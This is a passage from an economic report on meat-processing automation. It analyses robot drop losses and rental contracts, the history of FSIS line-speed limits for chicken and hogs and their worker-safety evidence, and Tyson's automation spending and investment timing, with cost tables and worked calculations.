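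The exception is a piece that falls on the floor. Takács, Nagyné Elek and Haidegger point out that food which slips from a gripper becomes contaminated and can't be sold. Suppose a chop is worth $2 and a worker lays 30 a minute. At the $79,000 a year assumed earlier for a boning worker, the labour costs about 2 cents a chop. A robot that dropped one chop in 200 would lose 1 cent a chop, half of what it saved on labour. Dropping one in 95 would cancel the whole saving, even before counting the price of the robot. Drops therefore have to be rare, but plants can measure them easily, and the robot doesn't have to match a skilled butcher's yield.

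### Paying by the month

Chef sells its robots as a service, so customers pay a recurring fee instead of buying the machine. Under such contracts, the supplier usually owns and maintains the robot. The table compares buying a robot with paying a recurring fee for one, assuming it replaces one packer on each of two shifts. The prices are assumptions because Chef does not publish its own.

| | Buying | Renting |
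|---|---|---|
| Cost at the start | $250,000 | None |
| Yearly cost after that | $25,000 upkeep | $100,000 fee |
| Yearly labour saved | $158,000 | $158,000 |
| Net gain after one year | −$117,000 | $58,000 |
| Net gain after five years | $415,000 | $290,000 |
| Loss if the robot never works and the plant removes it after six months | About $260,000 | $50,000 |

Buying a robot is cheaper than renting one if it works for several years, but renting is safer if the plant doubts that it will. The lower risk matters because companies such as Sanderson Farms have removed machines after a few years. Grylls (2026), in *The competition has the same machines. Now what?*, reported that the meat company Dunbia had taken robots out of its factory at Cross Hands in Wales. Renting also lets a manager pay a monthly fee out of the savings, without competing for the company's investment budget.

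Rental suits packing robots better than it suits Scott's lamb rooms. A supplier can move a robot arm from one tray line to another with modest changes, and Chef says its robots need no alterations to the existing line. Little of the 40 per cent that ANZCO spent on local work and installation could be recovered if the equipment were removed.

Renting shifts the upfront cost to the supplier. At $250,000 each, 1,000 robots would tie up $250 million of the supplier's money, and the supplier would bear the loss whenever a plant returned one. Rental can therefore speed up the first installations in many plants, but how fast the robots spread after that depends on how much investors will lend the supplier and how many customers keep paying.

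## Line-speed rules in the United States

Gutting machines now on sale can handle 250 chickens a minute, but regulations bar most American plants from running a line faster than 140 a minute. Few other machines in a meat plant have a legal limit so far below their capacity. If regulation holds back automation in this industry, the effect should be easiest to find in chicken gutting.

### What an inspector can see

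The Poultry Products Inspection Act requires government inspectors to examine every bird's carcass after slaughter, and a separate Act requires the same for hogs and cattle. The poultry Act does not limit line speed, according to FSIS. The agency bases its limit on how long an inspector needs for each carcass, which depends on how many inspectors are on the line and what plant employees have already done to the bird.

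Under one older system, each inspector examines up to 35 birds a minute, so a line with four inspectors can run at 140 a minute. Under the newer system, plant employees first remove diseased carcasses and trim defects, then a single inspector looks at every bird just before the chiller.

| Inspection system | Birds a minute per inspector | Seconds per bird |
|---|---|---|
| Typical large line in 1968 | 20 | 3.0 |
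| Older system, four inspectors on a line | 35 | 1.7 |
| Newer system, general limit | 140 | 0.43 |
| Newer system, with a waiver or under the 2026 proposal | 175 | 0.34 |

Each inspector checked four times as many birds under the newer system as under the older one, but the top line speed stayed at 140 birds per minute. FSIS needed fewer inspectors on each line, and the plants had to employ sorters.

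A better camera would not remove this limit, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2000, in a case about an FSIS pilot programme, that government inspectors have to do the inspecting themselves. A plant could use a camera to help its own employees sort carcasses, but an FSIS inspector would still have to inspect each bird.

### From 175 to 140 and back

FSIS designed that pilot in 1997 to test whether plant employees could take over the sorting. Twenty chicken plants, five turkey plants and five hog plants took part, and the chicken plants could run at up to 175 birds a minute. FSIS concluded that inspectors could still examine every bird at that speed. In 2012 it proposed 175 birds a minute as the limit for a new inspection system that any chicken plant could join.

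FSIS's final rule, *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014), set the limit at 140 birds per minute. FSIS said that, after reading the public comments, it wanted to see how more plants coped with the new system before letting them go faster. Unions saw the limit as a victory for lobbying by labour, food-safety and civil-rights groups, according to *No increase in line speeds in USDA Poultry Modernization Rule*, a notice from the IUF, an international federation of food workers' unions. The 20 pilot plants could still run at 175 under line-speed waivers, which FSIS grants to let individual plants exceed the general limit.

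In 2017 the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, asked FSIS to let plants in the new system run as fast as they could while keeping their food-safety controls working. FSIS rejected the petition in January 2018 but offered more plants waivers to run at up to 175 birds per minute. An applicant needed at least a year in the new system, *Salmonella* results within the federal standard and no recent serious violations. It also had to routinely run at least one line above 140, so a plant could not get a waiver without using it.

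FSIS stopped taking waiver applications in March 2020 because it had enough plants to judge the results. That July the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the main union in American meat plants, sued over the waivers, arguing that FSIS had ignored worker safety. In 2021 the Biden administration withdrew a proposal to raise the line-speed limit for all poultry plants (Insurance Journal, 2021).

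The lawsuit led to better evidence. In 2022 the court let FSIS reconsider the waivers, and FSIS decided plants could keep them only if they reported monthly data on worker safety and joined a study. Forty-nine of the 50 plants with waivers received new ones on those terms in March 2023, and the union's case ended the next month. FSIS published the study in January 2025. In March, under the second Trump administration, USDA extended the waivers again and said it would write a new rule.

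That rule, which FSIS proposed in February 2026, would let every chicken plant in the newer system run at up to 175 birds a minute, the limit the agency first proposed 14 years earlier. It would also raise the turkey limit from 55 to 60 birds a minute, based on data from the one turkey plant that has a waiver.

### The hog limit

The general limit for hogs is 1,106 an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. In October 2019 FSIS created a new inspection system and removed the limit for plants that joined it. The UFCW sued within a week on behalf of 30,000 pork workers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Meatpackers Piggyback on Department of Agriculture Deregulation* (2020). In 2020 a pork plant in Guymon, Oklahoma, became the first to speed up under the new rule, and workers there told Reuters that injuries had increased.

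A federal judge in Minnesota ordered the limit restored in March 2021 because FSIS had asked for public comments on worker safety and then failed to consider them. That made its decision "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision an agency has not properly reasoned. She didn't decide whether fast lines were dangerous, and the rest of the 2019 rule stayed in force. USDA chose not to appeal, according to People's World's *In win for UFCW workers, USDA dumps Trump pork line speedups*, and the limit returned at the end of June.

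FSIS then let six pork plants run faster in a trial, at maximum speeds between 1,206 and 1,450 hogs an hour. Those plants slaughtered about 19 per cent of American market hogs in 2024. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026), published alongside the chicken proposal, proposed removing the limit a second time. Each plant in the newer hog system would choose its own speed, and inspectors could slow the line if contamination rose or if they could not examine every carcass.

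Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026. Comments closed on 20 April, and in July FSIS was still working towards a final chicken rule, according to the National Chicken Council's *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026). OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules with large economic effects before agencies publish them, listed no FSIS rule in its *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) on 8 September. The limits therefore remain 140 birds a minute and 1,106 hogs an hour, except at plants with waivers.

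### *Salmonella* at 97 plants

FSIS's main evidence on food safety comes from the 97 chicken plants that operated under the newer inspection system between July 2018 and July 2019. The agency collected their line speeds, operating hours, *Salmonella* results and citations for breaking food-safety rules. L. A. Cox analysed the data under contract, using several statistical methods, including machine learning, and published the results in *Poultry Science* in 2021. Plants that ran above 140 birds per minute with a waiver did not have significantly more *Salmonella* or citations than the others.

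However, FSIS had chosen the fast plants partly for their good records. It gave waivers only to plants whose *Salmonella* results met the federal standard, which currently allows up to 9.8 per cent of carcass samples to test positive. If those plants were cleaner than average to begin with, faster lines could have made them somewhat less clean without making them worse than the rest. The results are therefore good evidence that well-run plants can operate safely above 140 birds per minute, but weaker evidence about plants with poor records.

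The 2026 proposal would drop the conditions under which FSIS gathered its evidence. FSIS considered keeping one of them by letting only plants with acceptable *Salmonella* results go above 140 birds per minute. In its middle estimate, that would have reduced the number of plants speeding up from 58 to 53 and the net benefit from $184 million a year to $166 million. FSIS rejected the idea as unnecessarily restrictive.

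FSIS believes that inspectors, who work in every plant, already provide the safeguard. The proposal would clarify that they can slow a line when *Salmonella* keeps turning up or citations accumulate. Plants would still have to test carcasses before and after chilling, but those with waivers would no longer have to test for *Salmonella* every week and send the results to FSIS.

Critics of the hog rule had reason to doubt that inspectors would step in. In a 2013 audit of the hog pilot, USDA's Inspector General found that plants had repeatedly broken safety rules without consequence and that FSIS had not overseen the pilot adequately. The audit is old and did not cover chicken plants, but it is relevant to a proposal that relies on inspectors to catch plants that run their lines too fast.

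In *NCC Submits Comments Supporting USDA Proposal to Increase Chicken Line Speeds* (2026), the National Chicken Council, a trade association, calculated from FSIS data that *Salmonella* illnesses per million pounds of chicken eaten had fallen 9.2 per cent since 2017. Waiver plants produce about a third of the chicken and many other things changed over those years, so the figure cannot show the effect of faster lines.

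### Pain and pace

The union's lawsuit led to a worker study by Harris-Adamson and colleagues, often called PULSE, which assessed manual jobs at 11 chicken plants. It found 81 per cent of workers at increased risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, nerves and joints), according to DTN's *USDA Allows Faster Processing Speeds* (2025). Forty per cent reported work-related pain, which was no more common at plants with faster gutting lines.

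The risk did rise with the piece rate, the number of pieces each worker handles per minute. Piece rates were similar at fast and slow plants because the fast plants had put more people on each job, run the hand lines more slowly, or both. If six people hang 150 live birds a minute, each hangs 25. At 175 birds a minute, each would have to hang about 29, a rise of 17 per cent. If the plant hired a seventh person, each would hang 25 again.

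USDA and the unions have both cited the study as support for their positions. USDA said in March 2025 that research had confirmed "no direct link between processing speeds and workplace injuries". The same week, UFCW (2025) said the studies had shown that line speeds harmed workers. The Star Tribune reported that the unions also pointed out that staffing has to keep up with speed to prevent injuries.

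The study supports USDA on the narrow question of whether workers at fast plants are worse off. But those plants had matched their staffing to their line speeds, and the proposal would not require other plants to do so. The study therefore cannot show what happens when a plant speeds up without adding workers, although the link between piece rate and risk suggests that more workers would be hurt.

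FSIS also paid for a study of the six pork plants in the hog trial. The agency judged the first data too weak to show how speed affected workers, and in February 2024 it changed the terms of the trial to get better measurements. Between July 2024 and January 2025 the researchers enrolled 574 workers and recorded their workload, physical strain and pain. They also recorded air quality, because plants spray carcasses with antimicrobial chemicals that workers can breathe in. All six plants had permission to exceed 1,106 hogs an hour, so the study had no comparison plants that had always kept to that limit.

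The National Chicken Council, the industry's trade group, instead cites recorded injuries and illnesses. It says chicken processors had 2.4 per 100 full-time workers in 2024, against 3.3 in food manufacturing as a whole. It also says the rate has fallen 90 per cent since 1994, which implies a 1994 rate of about 24.

These figures conflict with the PULSE results less than they seem to, because the two measure different things. The official rate is based on cases that employers record, while the researchers asked workers whether they were in pain, and many people keep working with sore hands. The official rate also covers a company's whole staff, including people who never use a knife. Its long decline is evidence against the idea that faster lines inevitably injure more people, because lines sped up over the same period. But machines were also taking over some of the worst hand jobs, and the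 rate doesn't show the two effects separately.

### Who is responsible for the workers

FSIS now argues that the safety of plant workers is not its responsibility, because the inspection laws protect people who eat meat and Congress gave worker safety to OSHA. The 2026 proposals would no longer require plants in the newer inspection systems to state each year that they have a programme for monitoring working conditions. The chicken industry spends about seven hours a year on these statements, and FSIS estimates that ending them would save $441.28.

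The 2021 hog ruling was based on FSIS's failure to consider workers. FSIS argues that the ruling is no longer good law and that the agency need not study worker safety, citing *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about a railway. The Court held that an agency reviewing a project's environmental effects need not study the effects of other projects it has no power to regulate.

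A court might disagree, because *Seven County* was about environmental reviews, while the Minnesota judge had applied a more general duty to respond to important public comments. FSIS also argues that even if it is wrong about the law, PULSE shows that limiting line speed is a poor way to prevent injuries. It had no such answer in 2019, so the new rules would be harder to overturn on the same grounds.

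No agency limits the pace of the hand work itself. In 2015 OSHA denied a petition for a work-speed standard in meat and poultry plants. It replied that injuries also depend on force, posture, cold and the number of repetitions, and that it lacked the resources to write such a standard. PULSE found that the piece rate was the factor that mattered, and employers remain free to set it.

The UFCW wants the government to require more staff at higher speeds, along with better injury reporting, earlier medical treatment and jobs that put less strain on workers. The union says its members and the public sent USDA more than 42,000 comments against the two proposals. It also expects faster lines to make meat less safe and to close some plants. USDA replied that inspectors will keep the power to slow or stop a line if food safety slips, according to Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests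 Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency*. This does not address the union's main worry, that a line could produce clean meat with too few workers for its speed.

### Faster gutting, more hand work

FSIS expects plants that speed up their lines to hire more people. In its middle case, 58 chicken plants without a waiver raise their speed by 15 per cent, the average increase among plants with one. That takes them from 140 to 161 birds a minute. FSIS assumes that each line then needs 13 more people on each shift (one sorter, 11 production workers and one manager). The 58 plants run 225 combinations of line and shift, so they would hire 2,925 people.

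Using FSIS's figures for pay, benefits and overheads, a crew of 13 costs about $1.18 million a year, so all 225 crews would cost about $266 million a year once every plant had sped up. FSIS's annual figure is lower, at $200 million, because the agency spreads the change over five years and discounts later costs.

Labour makes up about 99 per cent of the total cost. Equipment costs only $1.2 million a year across all the plants, because most already own machines that can run faster. FSIS assumes about half would make minor changes, such as adding a washer or a spray nozzle.

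| FSIS estimate, lines 15% faster | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that speed up | 23 | 58 | 85 |
| Their share of chickens in 2024 | 23% | 39% | 53% |
| People hired | 1,833 | 2,925 | 4,316 |
| Cost a year | $127 million | $202 million | $309 million |
| Saving a year | $223 million | $386 million | $534 million |
| Increase in industry capacity | 3.4% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

FSIS does not say what the 11 production workers would do, but few of them can be on the gutting line, where machines do almost everything. Most would presumably hang, rehang, cut, bone and pack. Twenty-one extra birds a minute would fill about half of a cone line running at 40 birds a minute, so 11 people is a plausible number, though a plant that bones every bird by hand would probably need more. FSIS is very unsure of the figure, and its range for the same 58 plants runs from 225 to 8,100 new employees.

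The estimate also shows why the unions want a staffing rule. Nearly all of the cost of speeding up is wages, so a plant that raised its speed without hiring would avoid nearly all of that cost. It could not raise its speed much this way, because an overstretched crew leaves meat on the bone and lets birds pile up. But it could still get a few extra birds a minute from each worker, and the PULSE results suggest that those workers would be injured more often.

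FSIS's estimate of the savings is much weaker than its estimate of the costs. The agency treats faster lines as an increase in the supply of chicken and calculates the effect on price from two elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and producers respond to price. Its values are 0.43 for buyers and 0.215 for producers, so:

fall in price = increase in supply ÷ (0.43 + 0.215)

FSIS estimates that the 5.8 per cent gain in capacity would increase supply by 4.5 per cent, which would lower the retail price by 7 per cent, from $2.43 to $2.26 a pound. The agency asked for comments on how a smaller gain in efficiency could cause a larger fall in price.

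The explanation is that FSIS drew its supply line so that the industry would produce 37 of its 47 billion pounds even if chicken sold for nothing. When producers respond so little to price, a small increase in supply is equivalent to a huge fall in costs. If faster lines instead made each pound 5.8 per cent cheaper to produce, the same elasticities would give a price fall of 5.8 × 0.215 ÷ 0.645, or about 1.9 per cent. Even that is probably too high, because much of the retail price goes to feed, transport and shops, which faster gutting lines don't make cheaper.

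FSIS's model partly supports the union's fear of closures. In the model, output rises by about 3 per cent, from 47 to 48.4 billion pounds, while capacity rises by 5.8 per cent. Some plants would therefore have to run fewer hours, and a company with several plants might prefer to close one. FSIS mentions as a benefit that a plant could slaughter the same number of birds in less time. At 161 birds a minute, the plant would need 13 per cent fewer hours, which would offset part of the cost of its extra workers.

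The hog estimate is even harder to accept. FSIS puts the benefits of removing the hog limit at $263 million a year and the industry's costs at only $9.7 million. At the $78,720 a year that FSIS assumes for a production worker in a chicken plant, $9.7 million would pay for about 120 workers in the whole pork industry. Pork plants also cut up the hogs they slaughter, so faster slaughter should send more carcasses to the workers who cut them.

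### How much the limit holds plants back

In 2024, 44 chicken plants had waivers to run at up to 175 birds a minute, and they slaughtered 33 per cent of the country's chickens. They averaged 161 birds a minute. The fastest quarter averaged 175, and the slowest quarter averaged 146. Several of the waiver plants in the 2018–19 data ran at between 140 and 160.

The limit of 175 birds per minute seems to hold back about 11 plants, while the others seem to be limited by other factors. FSIS lists the equipment and building, the size and health of the birds, and the number of trained sorters. These plants had asked for permission to run faster, so they are probably better able to do so than the average plant.

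The 140 limit matters to more plants. The National Chicken Council has complained that it puts companies without waivers at a disadvantage, and FSIS reports that other companies wanted waivers after it stopped accepting applications. The agency expects 23 to 85 plants to speed up if the rule becomes final. Plants that slaughter fewer than 10 million birds a year per line and shift probably do not reach 140 now and would not benefit.

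Even so, the effect on output is small. In the middle case the industry's capacity rises by 5.8 per cent over five years, a little over 1 per cent a year, and then stops rising. If 85 plants each ran 25 per cent faster, capacity would rise by 13 per cent. An economy growing at 20 per cent a year would grow by that much in about eight months.

A company can also slaughter more birds by building another line or another plant, because the limit applies to each line and not to the whole plant. FSIS's 58 plants average about four combinations of line and shift, which would fit two lines running two shifts a day. Building costs more than speeding up a machine the company already owns, so the limit makes growth more expensive without stopping it.

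The federal speed limit cannot explain why boning stayed manual, because it applies to the gutting line. No federal rule sets a speed for the cone lines further down, where workers bone the birds. Gutting was automated despite the limit, and boning stayed manual because a shoulder joint is much harder for a machine to handle than a body cavity.

A higher limit could even speed up the automation of boning, because it would send more birds to hand lines that plants already struggle to staff, and a boning machine brings in more money when it processes more birds. By the same reasoning, the 140 limit may have slightly slowed sales of boning machines.

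According to FSIS, the Netherlands is the only EU country with a fixed national line-speed limit. EU law requires only that line speed be compatible with animal welfare and food safety, and each country's veterinary authorities judge whether a plant can go faster. European plants bone almost all their chicken breasts by machine, probably more because of labour shortages, smaller birds and simpler cuts than because most EU countries have no fixed limit.

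### The cost of a rule that keeps changing

Uncertainty about the limit may have deterred investment more than the limit itself. A pork company that bought equipment in 2020 to run faster than 1,106 hogs an hour had to slow down in mid-2021, unless it later joined the trial. FSIS rewrote chicken plants' waivers in 2018 and 2023 and has extended them several times since. It estimated that ending the waivers would cost the industry about $348 million a year in lost savings, plus what plants would spend to return to slower lines.

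The Meat Institute, which represents meat packers, makes this argument itself. Its president, Julie Anna Potts, said that with "long overdue regulatory certainty" its members could invest in their plants, according to DTN's *USDA Proposes New Line Speeds Rule* (2026). Potts has a fair point given the history of the hog limit, though trade associations say this about most rules they like. A final rule would not settle the matter if the unions sued again or a later administration changed course.

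FSIS has also asked for comments on whether to follow Europe and drop the chicken limit altogether. The dozen or so plants that already run at 175 birds per minute could benefit substantially. The rest would first have to find enough people to hang, cut and bone the extra birds.

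## Tyson's automation programme and the timing of investment

In December 2021 Tyson Foods, the largest American meat company by sales, promised to spend more than $1.3 billion on automation over three years. It mainly set out to automate boning and packing, which no federal line-speed rule covers. Tyson's beef business was highly profitable and the company could not find enough workers, so its record is useful evidence on how fast a willing buyer can change its plants.

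### The plan

Tyson's chief executive, Donnie King, told investors that its plants had been running at about 80 per cent of capacity (5NEWS, 2021). The company was automating more than 100 of its American chicken-deboning lines, where it had the most trouble hiring and keeping people. Food Processing (2021) put planned spending for 2022 at $500 million, more than seven times the 2021 figure, which implies that Tyson spent only about $70 million in 2021.

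The machines were part of a wider savings programme. Tyson Foods (2021) forecast more than $1 billion in recurring savings by fiscal 2024 (its fiscal year ends around the end of September). More than $250 million would come from digital tools such as AI and predictive analytics. According to Reuters, King expected more than $450 million from automation. The remaining $300 million or so would have to come from running plants and offices better. Tyson also planned to open 12 plants within two years, adding about 1.3 billion pounds of capacity.

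### What Tyson reported

A year later the programme seemed to be ahead of schedule. Tyson Foods (2022) reported productivity savings of more than $700 million for fiscal 2022 in an investor presentation. According to Fortune (2022), King said the company would reach its $1 billion target a year early and that automation was "progressing faster than what we had planned". He named chicken deboning and packing as areas of progress but did not say how many jobs the machines would replace.

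The $700 million in savings covers the whole programme, and automation was probably a small part of it because Tyson had less than a year to order, install and adjust the machines. The company also measured the savings against its fiscal 2021 costs, according to an earlier Fortune article (2022), and its plants were short of workers that year. A plant that fills its vacancies spreads the cost of its managers, building and refrigeration over more meat, so its cost per pound falls even if it buys no machines.

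Tyson invested $1.9 billion in total in fiscal 2022. That figure includes new plants and ordinary repairs, so it cannot be used to work out how much of the $500 million planned for automation was actually spent. Boston Consulting Group estimated that American meat processors spent about 5 per cent of their capital investment on advanced automation in 2023, as Thomas reported. If Tyson kept to its plan in 2022, it spent about a quarter of its capital investment on automation. Tyson may have been far ahead of its rivals, but it may also have counted ordinary equipment as automation or spent less than it had planned.

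There is little evidence on how many of the 100 deboning lines Tyson converted, but deboning by hand was still the norm across the industry in 2023 and 2024.

### A billion dollars against a four-billion swing

Tyson made an operating loss of $395 million in fiscal 2023, the year it expected to reach its savings target. The table uses figures from Tyson Foods' *Form 10-K* (2024), its annual report to regulators.

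| Fiscal year | Sales | Cost of sales | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $53.3 billion | $46.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2023 | $52.9 billion | $50.3 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 2024 | $53.3 billion | $49.7 billion | $3.6 billion |

Tyson's gross profit fell by $4 billion in one year, four times the yearly saving it had promised. Cattle had become scarcer, and chicken and pork prices had fallen. Even if Tyson achieved the savings, they were too small to protect it from changes in the prices of animals, feed and meat.

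The recovery in 2024 is just as hard to attribute to automation. The chicken division earned an operating margin of 6 per cent, within the 5 to 7 per cent range Tyson had promised in 2021. But cheaper feed cut the division's costs by about $895 million that year. Feed made up roughly 56 per cent of the cost of growing a chicken, so a change in the price of corn or soybeans can easily hide the effect of a new deboning line.

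Tyson was also shrinking. In 2023 it announced it would close six American chicken plants. Closing and disposing of plants of all kinds cost it $322 million in fiscal 2023 and $182 million in fiscal 2024. The total is about what it had planned to spend on automation in 2022.

Tyson's rivals had similar trouble. Thomas reported that JBS, the world's largest meatpacker, lost nearly $200 million in 2023, and that Smithfield's parent company lost $624 million on pork in the United States and Mexico but earned $1 billion from packaged meats.

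### Why beef slumps last for years

Meat companies buy equipment when profits are high and keep using what they have when profits fall. This investment cycle is slowest in beef because a cattle herd takes years to grow.

Tyson buys cattle on the open market and raises none itself. Drought has cut the American herd to its smallest in 75 years, according to Imbornone. To rebuild it, ranchers have to keep young females for breeding instead of selling them for slaughter, so the supply of beef cattle falls further before it rises. A heifer kept today will take about three years to produce a calf ready for slaughter. Meanwhile, packers bid against one another for the remaining cattle, and their plants run below capacity.

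Tyson Foods (2022) described its beef operations as "historically strong" in its fiscal 2022 results. The division lost $381 million in fiscal 2024, according to Arkansas Business (2025). In fiscal 2025 it lost $1.1 billion on sales of $21.6 billion, or about 5 cents per dollar of sales.

In November 2025 Tyson announced that it would close its beef plant in Lexington, Nebraska, and cut its plant in Amarillo, Texas, from two shifts to one (American Ag Network, *Tyson Foods Announces Network Changes to Strengthen Long-Term Beef Business*, 2025). Imbornone put the combined effect at 7 to 9 per cent of national beef-processing capacity. The following August Tyson Foods (2026) said it would also close a beef plant in Joslin, Illinois, and a meat-packing plant in Eagle Mountain, Utah, and try to sell a third plant in Washington state. Zimmerman (2026), in *Tyson to close more beef plants amid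 cattle shortage*, reported at least 2,500 layoffs.

Tyson had cut its investment plans by then. It planned to spend $700 million to $1 billion on all capital projects in fiscal 2026, according to The Poultry Site's *Tyson Foods Q4 sales fall short but profit tops forecasts* (2025). That is at most about half of what it invested in fiscal 2022. Spending fell partly because Tyson had finished several new plants. But the cut came at a bad time for automation, since a company losing money on every animal has the most to gain from lower costs.

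A shortage of cash is only part of the explanation, because Tyson could have bought more machines. Its operating cash flow rose 13 per cent to $2.43 billion in fiscal 2026, more than twice the top of its planned capital budget, and it raised its dividend. It did so despite losing $514 million on beef in the last quarter alone, according to International Business Times' *Tyson Foods Stock Jumps 10% as Revenue Tops Forecasts and Dividend Rises* (2026). Not every packer cuts back in a slump. Cargill told Thomas in 2024, when cattle were already scarce, that it would spend more than $700 million over several years to automate parts of its meat and egg business.

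A slump also makes each machine a worse purchase, even for a company that can afford it.

### When to replace a working line

A firm that wants the lowest cost keeps its old line as long as:

old running cost per pound < new running cost per pound + (yearly capital charge ÷ pounds produced a year)

Running cost includes wages, energy, repairs and the value of any meat the line leaves on the bone. The price the firm paid for the old line does not matter, because replacing the line does not recover that money. Only the old line's resale value counts, which is usually small for a worn machine.

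The capital charge is the yearly amount that repays the price of the new line and earns the return the firm requires. It depends on the required return, r, and the number of years the line will last, n:

yearly charge = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

In 2021 Tyson was aiming for a return of about 12 per cent on invested capital. To earn that return and recover the price of a new line over eight years, Tyson would need 20 per cent of the price each year. For a $10 million line that is $2 million a year, or 4 cents a pound if the line produces 50 million pounds a year. The line has to cut running costs by more than that.

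At the same rate, Tyson's $1.3 billion plan would have carried a charge of $260 million a year. Savings of $450 million a year would cover that. But Reuters described the $450 million as cumulative, which could mean the total by fiscal 2024. If so, the savings averaged about $150 million a year and did not cover the charge in those years, although they would probably have grown as more machines came into service.

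The charge per pound rises when the line produces less. The table shows the effect for the $10 million line.

| Use of the line | Pounds a year | Saving needed per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 million | 4 cents |
| 80 per cent | 40 million | 5 cents |
| Half, such as one shift instead of two | 25 million | 8 cents |

A machine that saves 6 cents a pound is therefore worth buying at 80 per cent of capacity but not at half. When Tyson cut Amarillo to one shift, it doubled the saving per pound that any new machine there would need to be worth buying. By August 2026 Tyson was planning to bring back the second shift as cattle became available. A manager deciding on a machine in the meantime could not have known which row of the table would apply.

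Closing plants helps with this problem. Tyson said its 2026 changes would let it slaughter a similar number of cattle in fewer plants, so the remaining plants should run fuller and have more reason to automate. But this depends on the supply of cattle. USDA expected American beef production to fall by about 3 per cent in fiscal 2026, according to High Plains Journal's *Tyson to realign its beef network* (2026), and International Business Times reported a forecast of a further 2 per cent fall in fiscal 2027.

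### Reasons to wait even longer

A new line costs the plant more than its purchase price, partly because the plant has to stop the old line to install it. Suppose installation takes three weeks on a line that produces 50 million pounds a year, and the plant normally earns 25 cents a pound after paying for the animal and other costs that stop with the line. The plant then loses about $0.7 million. Mechanics also need time to adjust the new machines, which took Butterball 12 to 18 months. If the new line leaves an extra 1 per cent of the meat on the bone during its first year, at $2.50 a pound, the plant loses another $1.25 million. These losses raise the cost of a $10 million line to about $12 million, and the required saving from 4 cents a pound to 4.8.

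Stopping a line costs a plant least in a slump, when it has spare hours and earns little on each pound. But the firm has the money to buy machines in a boom, when stopping a line costs most because customers want all the meat it can produce.

Tyson has tried to lower installation costs. In slides from February 2023 that USDA (2023) published, the company described moving from machines highly customised for one plant to compact modules that it could use in many. A module is also easier to move if a plant closes.

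Expected improvements in machines are another reason to delay. Suppose a machine on sale now saves 5 cents a pound and carries the 4-cent charge. The plant gains 1 cent a pound, or $0.5 million a year, and $4 million over eight years. If a machine that saves 7 cents goes on sale in two years at the same price, a plant that waits gains $1.5 million a year for the remaining six years, or $9 million. A plant that buys now will not switch when the better machine arrives, because the extra 2 cents of saving would not cover another 4-cent charge.

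Even if the better machine has a one-in-five chance of arriving, waiting is worth about $4.2 million on average, slightly more than buying now, provided the plant buys today's machine in year three if the better one hasn't come. Rapid progress in robot vision and control could therefore slow sales for a while, because buyers would expect next year's robot to be better.

This argument is weaker when a plant cannot hire enough people and loses sales while it waits, which was Tyson's position in 2021. It is also weaker when the supplier can improve an installed robot with new software, because the buyer gets much of the improvement without buying another one, or when the plant rents the robot and can return it. The argument is strongest for heavy machines whose cutting tools and frames determine what they can do, such as Scott's lamb cutter or a breast-deboning line.

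### New plants and old ones

The rule is much easier to satisfy in a new plant, which has to buy a line anyway. Suppose a line built around hand work costs $4 million, an automated one costs $10 million, and the machines save 3 cents a pound. The new plant automates, because the charge on the extra $6 million is only 2.4 cents a pound. An existing plant with a working hand line would pay the charge on the full $10 million, or 4 cents a pound, so it keeps its workers. Builders can also leave room for the machines in a new plant, while an old plant may have to move walls, drains and conveyors.

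Tyson's plant in Danville, Virginia, opened in late 2023, cost $300 million and makes about 4 million pounds of cooked chicken a week. According to Thomas, it can produce 20 to 30 per cent more nuggets, strips and wings than a similar older plant in Arkansas, with 250 fewer people. Robots sort the bags, pack them into boxes and stack the boxes on pallets. Conveyors take the pallets to automated shelving in a freezer 120 feet high. Packaging World's *Tyson Foods Opens 325,000-sq-ft Fully Cooked Food Production Plant* describes it as one of the company's most automated plants.

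The comparison involves only two plants, and the older one may have been less efficient for reasons unrelated to robots. Most of the automation Thomas describes is at the end of the process, where the machines handle bags and boxes of similar shape. Danville is therefore better evidence about packing than about the deboning that Tyson emphasised in 2021.

The labour savings would probably not have justified replacing the Arkansas plant while it still worked. At the $79,000 per worker assumed earlier, 250 people cost about $20 million a year. Even if the new plant lasts 30 years, a 12 per cent return on $300 million requires about $37 million a year. The older plant would need more people to match Danville's output, which narrows the gap. But Tyson built Danville mainly to sell more chicken, and it could then choose the best equipment for the new building.

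If companies install most machines when they build new plants, the machines will spread slowly in an industry that grows slowly. Tyson, using USDA figures, forecasts that American chicken production will rise by about 1 per cent in fiscal 2027. If production grew at that rate for a decade and new plants supplied only the growth, they would produce less than a tenth of the country's chicken by the end. For the machines to spread faster, companies would also have to close old plants.

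New plants also close. Tyson's $300 million plant at Eagle Mountain, built to cut and pack beef and pork into trays for shops, opened in August 2021 with room to expand. According to *Fab Food Plant* (Costa, 2022), automation and better design had cut its labour needs by 22 per cent compared with similar plants. A robot that Tyson helped to develop opened and emptied the large cardboard containers of meat, and slicers used cameras to choose the best cuts. Tyson intended to test ideas there before using them in its other plants of the same kind.

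At its full staff of 1,200, the plant would have needed about 340 fewer people than a conventional one, saving about $27 million a year at the same assumed wage. Tyson nevertheless decided, because of the cattle shortage, to close it five years after it opened and move the work to plants in better locations.

In June 2026 Pilgrim's Pride, a rival chicken company, announced that it would spend about $75 million, a quarter of what Danville cost, to expand its plant in Ellijay, Georgia. According to The Poultry Site's *Pilgrim's Pride to invest $75M in Georgia poultry plant* (2026), Ellijay will slaughter and portion more birds and make more boneless products. Pilgrim's will stop slaughtering at its plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee, which affects 348 workers, but will keep that plant's deboning equipment to support Ellijay.

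This choice fits the replacement rule. Slaughter and gutting are already highly mechanised, so the company gains by running more birds through one set of machines. It has already paid for the deboning rooms in Chattanooga, and keeping them means it does not have to buy new deboning capacity for now.

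## Workers, wages and output per hour

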